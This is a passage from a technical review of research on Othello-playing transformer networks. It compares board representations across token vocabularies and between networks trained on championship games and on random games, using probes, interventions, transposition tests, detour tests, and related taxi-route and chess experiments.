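Even when a network represented the board similarly for two languages, training it in one did not necessarily improve its play in the other. Hua and colleagues first trained networks on games that all began with the same three moves, which left them room to improve, and then fine-tuned them on ordinary games in one language. Even with eight anchors and well-aligned board representations, the networks got worse in the other language. When networks read two languages but predicted moves in a common third vocabulary, fine-tuning in one Atomic language improved both equally. Transfer probably failed without the common vocabulary because the network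 had separate steps for turning the board into moves in each language.

### Whether the two projects disagree

*MetaOthello* cites mOthello as finding that alignment between vocabularies requires anchor tokens. Yet Classic and Iago align with a similarity of 0.98, even though scrambling the tokens removes the shared meanings that anchors provide. The two results come from different measurements, so they don't necessarily conflict.

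Hua and colleagues applied their probe without any rotation, and it failed when the languages had no anchors. Chawla and colleagues likewise found that the raw similarity between Classic and Iago was no higher than chance. They found agreement only after fitting a rotation, which Hua and colleagues never tried. Both results are consistent with an account in which a network can learn the same arrangement of the board for two vocabularies, and shared tokens lead it to use the same directions for both. This account also fits the high raw similarity between Classic and NoMidFlip, where every token names the same square.

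Hua and colleagues allowed for one transformation, swapping black and white. Some of their probes predicted a nearly perfect board in the other language, but with the colours swapped. They counted this as agreement, reasoning that the swapped board contains the same information. The same reasoning applies to a rotated board.

Still, nobody has shown that the unaligned mOthello networks contain the same board up to a rotation. Chawla and colleagues trained their two-game networks on more than 50 times as many games, counting repetitions, and used scrambled tokens rather than separate ones. A test would be to fit a rotation between two mOthello languages without anchors, using some of the games, and then apply the probe to rotated activations from other games. If the boards do match up to a rotation, the probe's accuracy should rise from 53% to nearly the 97% that the aligned networks reached.

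Shared directions do not strictly require anchors either. When Hua and colleagues trained a network on 20 Atomic languages without anchors, the languages fell into clusters, and a probe trained on one language worked well on others in its cluster but poorly on those outside it. The languages may share directions partly because 20 separate boards of 128 dimensions each would not fit into 512 dimensions without overlapping.

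They also trained nine networks on five Atomic languages, changing only the seed. Some of these networks showed clusters, but none aligned all five languages. The seed can therefore affect which vocabularies share a board representation within a network. This is one of the few direct observations of what a seed changes in an Othello model.

### Why agreement inside one network is easier

Both projects compare representations within a single network, so neither shows that separately trained networks represent the board in the same way. A network trained on two games processes both through the same attention heads and feed-forward layers. The same weights can handle both games if the boards are represented in a similar form, which can lead training to make them similar. This does not apply to separately trained networks, because they share no weights.

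Chawla and colleagues also trained each network only once, with seed 42, and tested only one architecture and equal mixtures of two games. The finding that the games share structure probably doesn't depend on the seed, because it appears in several networks. The path through layers 4 and 5 comes from one network, and could well run through different layers with another seed.

Outside Othello, *Convergent World Representations* (2026) reports that models trained on several tasks developed aligned geometries even when they had no tasks in common, while models trained on different single tasks developed different geometries. If this carries over to Othello, networks trained on several versions of the game might develop more similar board representations than networks trained on only one version each.

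The networks that Chawla and colleagues have released would allow a first test without new training. One learned only Classic and another learned only Iago. The two games differ only in the names of the squares, so the Iago network in effect learned Classic with different starting vectors for its tokens. Researchers could check whether, after a rotation, the Classic network's board probe can read the Iago network's board. Because both networks used the same seed, most of their other starting weights may have been identical, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement between networks with different seeds. If the probe clearly failed, the result would be more informative, because it would show that even two networks with so much in common can represent the board differently.

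## Random games compared with championship games

Nearly all the board representations described so far come from networks trained on random games. Li and colleagues also trained their original design on championship games, and that network did worse on every test researchers have applied to both. The two training sets differ in three ways, so this doesn't prove that human play is a poor way to learn the rules.

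The training sets differ most obviously in size. The championship network was trained on about 112,000 games, and the synthetic network on nearly 180 times as many. The games are about equally long, averaging 59.8 and 60.0 moves in the copies that Yuan and Søgaard used.

The games also cover different positions. Championship players return to familiar openings and avoid obvious blunders, while random games include positions that sensible players would avoid.

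Finally, championship players choose moves for their quality rather than at random. In a given position, two or three moves might account for nearly every choice, and a legal move that nobody plays looks the same in the data as an illegal one. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) makes the same point about chess models trained on strong play.

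### The board in the championship network

These are the shares of squares, in percent, that Li and colleagues' probes for black, white and empty misclassified:

| Layer | Linear, championship | Linear, synthetic | Nonlinear, championship | Nonlinear, synthetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
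| 5 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

Probes on the championship network's best layer misclassified about six of the 64 squares per board, compared with about one for the synthetic network. The championship network still carries information about the board, since nonlinear probes on an untrained network misclassified at least 25.4% of squares, or about 16 per board.

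Probe error is similar in the two networks after the first layer. It then keeps falling until layer 7 in the synthetic network, but reaches its lowest point at layer 4 in the championship network. The probe errors fit two explanations. The championship network may use its later layers to evaluate moves, or it may have been trained on too few games to learn the remaining corrections to the board.

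The linear columns are of little use for comparing the two networks, because linear probes for black and white also fail on the synthetic one. Nanda and colleagues tried relative coding only on that network, but Li and colleagues released the weights of both, so running the same probes on the championship network would take little work.

Li and colleagues also plotted the probe direction for each square in three dimensions. For both trained networks, neighbouring squares lie near each other and form a recognizable grid, though even the untrained network produces a jumbled grid. They compared the plots by eye, and the plots show more about the layout of the squares than about who owns the discs.

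For interventions, Li and colleagues give no separate error count for the championship network. They do show how edits affect it, using what they call latent saliency maps. For each square, they edit the represented disc and calculate

S = p₀ − p₁

where p₀ is the probability of the network's top move before the edit and p₁ is its probability afterwards. A high S means that the move depends on that square.

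In the synthetic network, the high values fall almost entirely on the squares that make the move legal. In the championship network, those squares usually have high values too, but so do many others. Li and colleagues attribute this to strong moves depending on features of the whole board. Another possible reason is that the edits are less precise, because they rely on a probe that gets more squares wrong. The maps are evidence that the championship network's predictions depend on the representation the probe reads. They don't show whether its new predictions are legal on the edited board, which the error counts measure for the synthetic network.

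### Two openings, one board

Probes and edits require access to a network's activations. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which preceded the inductive bias probe, compared the same two networks using only the probabilities they give to moves.

Their tests rely on the fact that different orders of moves can lead to the same board, which players call a transposition. Here is one that takes three moves:

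| Move | First order | Second order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | D3, flips D4 to black | C4, flips D4 to black |
| White | C3, flips D4 to white | C3, flips D4 to white |
| Black | C4, flips D4 to black | D3, flips D4 to black |

Both orders leave black discs on C4, D3, D4, D5 and E4, and white discs on C3 and E5. White's only legal moves are C5 and E3. A model that tracks the board and bases its predictions on that alone should predict the same continuations after both openings.

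Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed if the model gives every move in it a probability above 1%. Write L_m(s) for the continuations that model m allows after opening s, and L(q) for those that the rules allow from board q. Take two openings s₁ and s₂ that lead to boards q₁ and q₂. The model's boundary, B_m, is the set of shortest continuations that it allows after s₁ but not after s₂. "Shortest" means that without its last move, the continuation would be allowed after both. The true boundary, B, is the same set according to the rules. The two scores are

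precision = |B_m ∩ (L(q₁) \ L(q₂))| / |B_m|

recall = |B ∩ (L_m(s₁) \ L_m(s₂))| / |B|

where the backslash means "but not in". Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct, and recall is the share of the true distinctions that the model makes.

The compression test uses two openings that reach the same board. The same continuations are then legal after both, so anything in B_m is a mistake. A pair scores 1 if B_m is empty and 0 otherwise. The distinction test uses two openings of the same length that reach different boards, and it reports precision and recall.

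Listing every continuation would take far too long, so Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 for each pair. They ran each test 1,000 times:

| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The synthetic network is almost perfect. The championship network can tell some boards apart, but on the compression test it does no better than an untrained network.

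It is hard to accept Vafa and colleagues' claim that the older measures miss this contrast because both networks perform similarly on them. The championship network's legal-move error rate is 5.17% and the synthetic network's is 0.01%, and these look similar only when written as accuracies. If errors were independent, the championship network would predict at least one illegal move in about 96% of 60-move games, and the synthetic network in fewer than 1%. The nonlinear probes also separate the two networks clearly.

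### Games with detours

In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues let each network play both sides of a game by always choosing its top move. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced that move with another legal one. A random detour is any legal move, and an adversarial detour is the legal move that the network considers least likely. The table gives the share of games in which every move was legal:

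| Chance of a detour at each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Championship, random detours | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Synthetic, random detours | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Championship, adversarial detours | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Synthetic, adversarial detours | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The championship network's perfect score without detours may be based on only a handful of games, because a network that always plays its top move produces the same game every time from the same opening.

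If each move has a 1% chance of a detour, about 55% of 60-move games contain none. Almost all of the legal games must come from this group. Only about a quarter to a third of the games with a detour stayed legal.

Some of the collapse comes from the championship network's usual error rate, which alone would leave only about 4% of full games legal. The score of 0.05 at a 10% chance of random detours is no worse than that.

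When each move has a 50% chance of being a detour, the network chooses only about 30 moves per game. At its usual error rate, about 20% of games would be legal, but only 1% were, which implies that its error rate rose to about 14% per move. These estimates are rough because errors probably cluster in certain games, but they suggest that the championship network is considerably worse at following the rules once a game leaves the range of human play.

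### Strategy or ignorance

A model of strong play should give a probability near zero both to illegal moves and to legal moves that nobody makes. A test based on which continuations a model allows may therefore lower its score for having learned strategy. This objection is more serious for some tests than for others.

This problem is most serious for the distinction test. Suppose a model predicts human play perfectly and gives only half of the legal moves in each position a probability above 1%. It would then allow only about a quarter of the legal two-move continuations, so its recall would be low even if it represented every disc correctly. Precision can also fall. If a move is good on one board and legal but terrible on the other, the model will allow it only on the first board, and the test will count this as a false distinction.

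Strategy alone, however, can't explain a failure on the compression test. The best move depends only on the board and whose turn it is, so a perfect strategist would allow the same continuations after two openings that lead to the same board with the same player to move.

A perfect predictor of human games, however, might predict different replies after two move orders that reach the same board, because people have habits. The board from the transposition above is its own mirror image along the diagonal from A1 to H8, and the reflection swaps C5 with E3, so these two replies are equally good. If players usually reply C5 after one order and E3 after the other, an accurate model of their games will learn the same pattern. This can't happen with random games, because once the board is known, the order of earlier moves carries no further information about the next one.

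The scoring also heavily penalizes small differences. If a board arises early in the game, 30 full continuations contain about 1,500 moves, and the score is 0 if even one of them falls below 1% after the other opening. If this happened to just 0.5% of moves, independently, fewer than one pair in a thousand would pass.

The 1% threshold suits the synthetic network particularly well. If ten moves are legal, the network gives each a probability of about 10%, far above the threshold, and gives illegal moves almost none. A model of human play gives many moves probabilities around 1%, so a tiny change can drop a move below the threshold and make it count as forbidden.

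In a similar experiment with taxi routes in Manhattan, Vafa and colleagues lowered the threshold from 1% to 0.0001%, and the compression score of a model trained on shortest routes rose from 0.10 to 0.70. They don't report this check for Othello, so the championship network's compression score of 0.00 shows that its predictions depend on move order, but not how much.

The test boards also put the championship network at a disadvantage. Vafa and colleagues took them from 1,000 simulated random games, so they resembled the synthetic network's training positions but were often unlike the championship network's. Repeating the test with transpositions from championship games would show whether the championship network treats equal boards as the same in openings that are common in its training data.

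None of these objections applies to the detours. People answer a strange move with a legal one, so a model of their play should too. The test requires only one legal move from the network, not all of them. The detours are therefore the best evidence that the championship network hasn't learned part of the rules, rather than merely leaving out bad moves.

### Equal numbers of games

*Agentic Large Language Models* attributes the contrast between the two networks to coverage, because random play reaches all parts of the game while human play reaches only a small part. This explanation is plausible, but it leaves out the difference in size between the two training sets.

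Yuan and Søgaard trained their models on equal numbers of games from the two sources. These are the legal-move error rates, in percent, of the non-pretrained models after 20,000 games:

| Family | Championship | Synthetic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 17.7 | 26.8 |
| BART | 16.6 | 31.7 |
| T5 | 15.2 | 28.7 |
| Flan-T5 | 4.8 | 23.7 |
| LLaMA-2 | 16.5 | 35.4 |
| Mistral | 14.8 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 17.3 | 37.8 |

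With training sets of equal size, models trained on championship games had a lower error rate than models trained on random games in 27 of 28 comparisons, including those with pretrained models and those with 2,000 games. The exception is non-pretrained GPT-2 with 2,000 games, where the rates were almost equal (49.8% for championship games and 49.2% for random games).

The better results of the models trained on championship games don't show that they had better board representations, because Yuan and Søgaard tested each model on held-out games from its own source, and human games are easier to predict. A model can memorize popular openings and learn which squares players usually take at each stage. Its top move will then often be legal even if it has misjudged several discs. Random games have no such patterns, so the model has to work out which moves are legal. The comparison would be more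 informative if each model had also been tested on positions from the other source.

The figures are more useful for judging the effect of size. With 200,000 random games, more than the whole championship collection, the non-pretrained models still had error rates of at least 13.6%. A synthetic network trained on only 112,000 games would probably have an error rate far above 0.01%, and its board representation would probably be poor too. The caveat about short training runs also applies here, but much of the gap between Li and colleagues' two networks may come from the number of games.

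### Evidence from routes and chess

The taxi experiment helps to separate size from coverage. Vafa and colleagues trained one model on 2.9 million shortest routes, another on 31 million routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third on 91 million random walks through the streets:

| Training routes | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
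| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Training a much larger model on ten times as many purposeful routes brought almost no improvement, but training on random walks, with only three times as many routes again, brought a large one. A test with detours, which doesn't penalize strategy, gave the same result. With a 10% chance of an adversarial detour, the two models trained on purposeful routes completed 6% and 4% of their journeys legally, while the random-walk model completed nearly all of them. More data of the same narrow kind may therefore not help much, although learning a street map is very different from learning an Othello board.

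Balogh and Jelasity's chess experiments point in a less tidy direction. They trained models with 86 million parameters on random games and on games played to win, including sets of 500,000 of each. The model then played black against a program that made only legal moves. These are the shares of games in which the model made an illegal move, for models trained in the ordinary way to predict the next token:

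| Training games | White plays at random | White plays the model's own preferred legal moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500,000 random | 95.4% | 41.9% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 82.3% | 51.3% |
| 10 million random | 67.3% | 17.2% |
| 8 million by a chess engine | 14.9% | 19.0% |
| 16 million human | 10.7% | 28.7% |

Neither random nor purposeful games are clearly better training data when the training sets are the same size. Against an opponent making random moves, the models trained on purposeful games did better, by a wide margin when the training sets were large. This result may overstate their knowledge of the rules, because a model that plays chess well can checkmate a random player early and so has fewer chances to make an illegal move.

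Each of these games began with ten moves from the model's own training data. When Balogh and Jelasity instead began with 60 random moves, the model trained on 16 million human games failed against random play 49.5% of the time, up from 10.7%. Against a program that looked for the moves most likely to provoke an error, its failure rate rose from about 39% to 86.4%. As with the Othello detours, a model trained on human games can seem to have learned the rules until the game becomes unfamiliar.

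A model may make an illegal move because its internal board is wrong or because it fails to use a correct one. Balogh and Jelasity tested this with linear probes in games where white tried to make the decoded board as inaccurate as possible. Only 19.3% of the illegal moves by the model trained on 16 million human games would have been legal on the decoded board, compared with 14.4% for the model trained on 10 million random games. A wrong board therefore explains few of the errors in either model.

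Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded boards have little influence on the predictions. However, they probed only the last layer. In Othello networks, edits to the board also failed at that layer but worked in the middle layers. The same check on the middle layers of the Othello championship network would show whether its illegal moves come from the discs it misplaces.

### Separating the three differences

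Baldwin's network learned the Othello board from games whose players had a favourite corner, so a strong preference among moves doesn't prevent a network from doing so when it has plenty of games. But the players sometimes ignored their favourite corner, so these games probably covered far more positions than championship games do.

To measure the effect of dataset size, researchers could train a network of Li and colleagues' design on 112,000 random games, with as many passes through the data as the championship network had. They could then run relative-coding probes on both networks, using positions from both random and championship games. If the two networks' board representations were equally poor, coverage and strategy would explain little of the difference originally seen between random and championship training. Training on a mixture of the two kinds of games would show whether a modest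 number of random games is enough to fix the championship network's poor board representation. The mixed training sets in *MetaOthello* can't be used to test this, because they contain only random games.

Separating coverage from strategy requires a different kind of training, which Balogh and Jelasity tried in chess. They kept the positions from purposeful games but removed the preference for good moves by training the model to spread its probability evenly over all the legal choices, instead of predicting what the player did.

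Chess models did poorly whether they were trained on human or random games. Against random play, the model trained on 16 million human games failed in 91.4% of games, and the one trained on 10 million random games failed in 87.4%. But many of the models broke down when a game ran past 150 moves, the maximum length in their training data, so the failure rates partly reflect game length. Othello is better suited to comparing the two kinds of training data because its games can't last longer than 60 moves.
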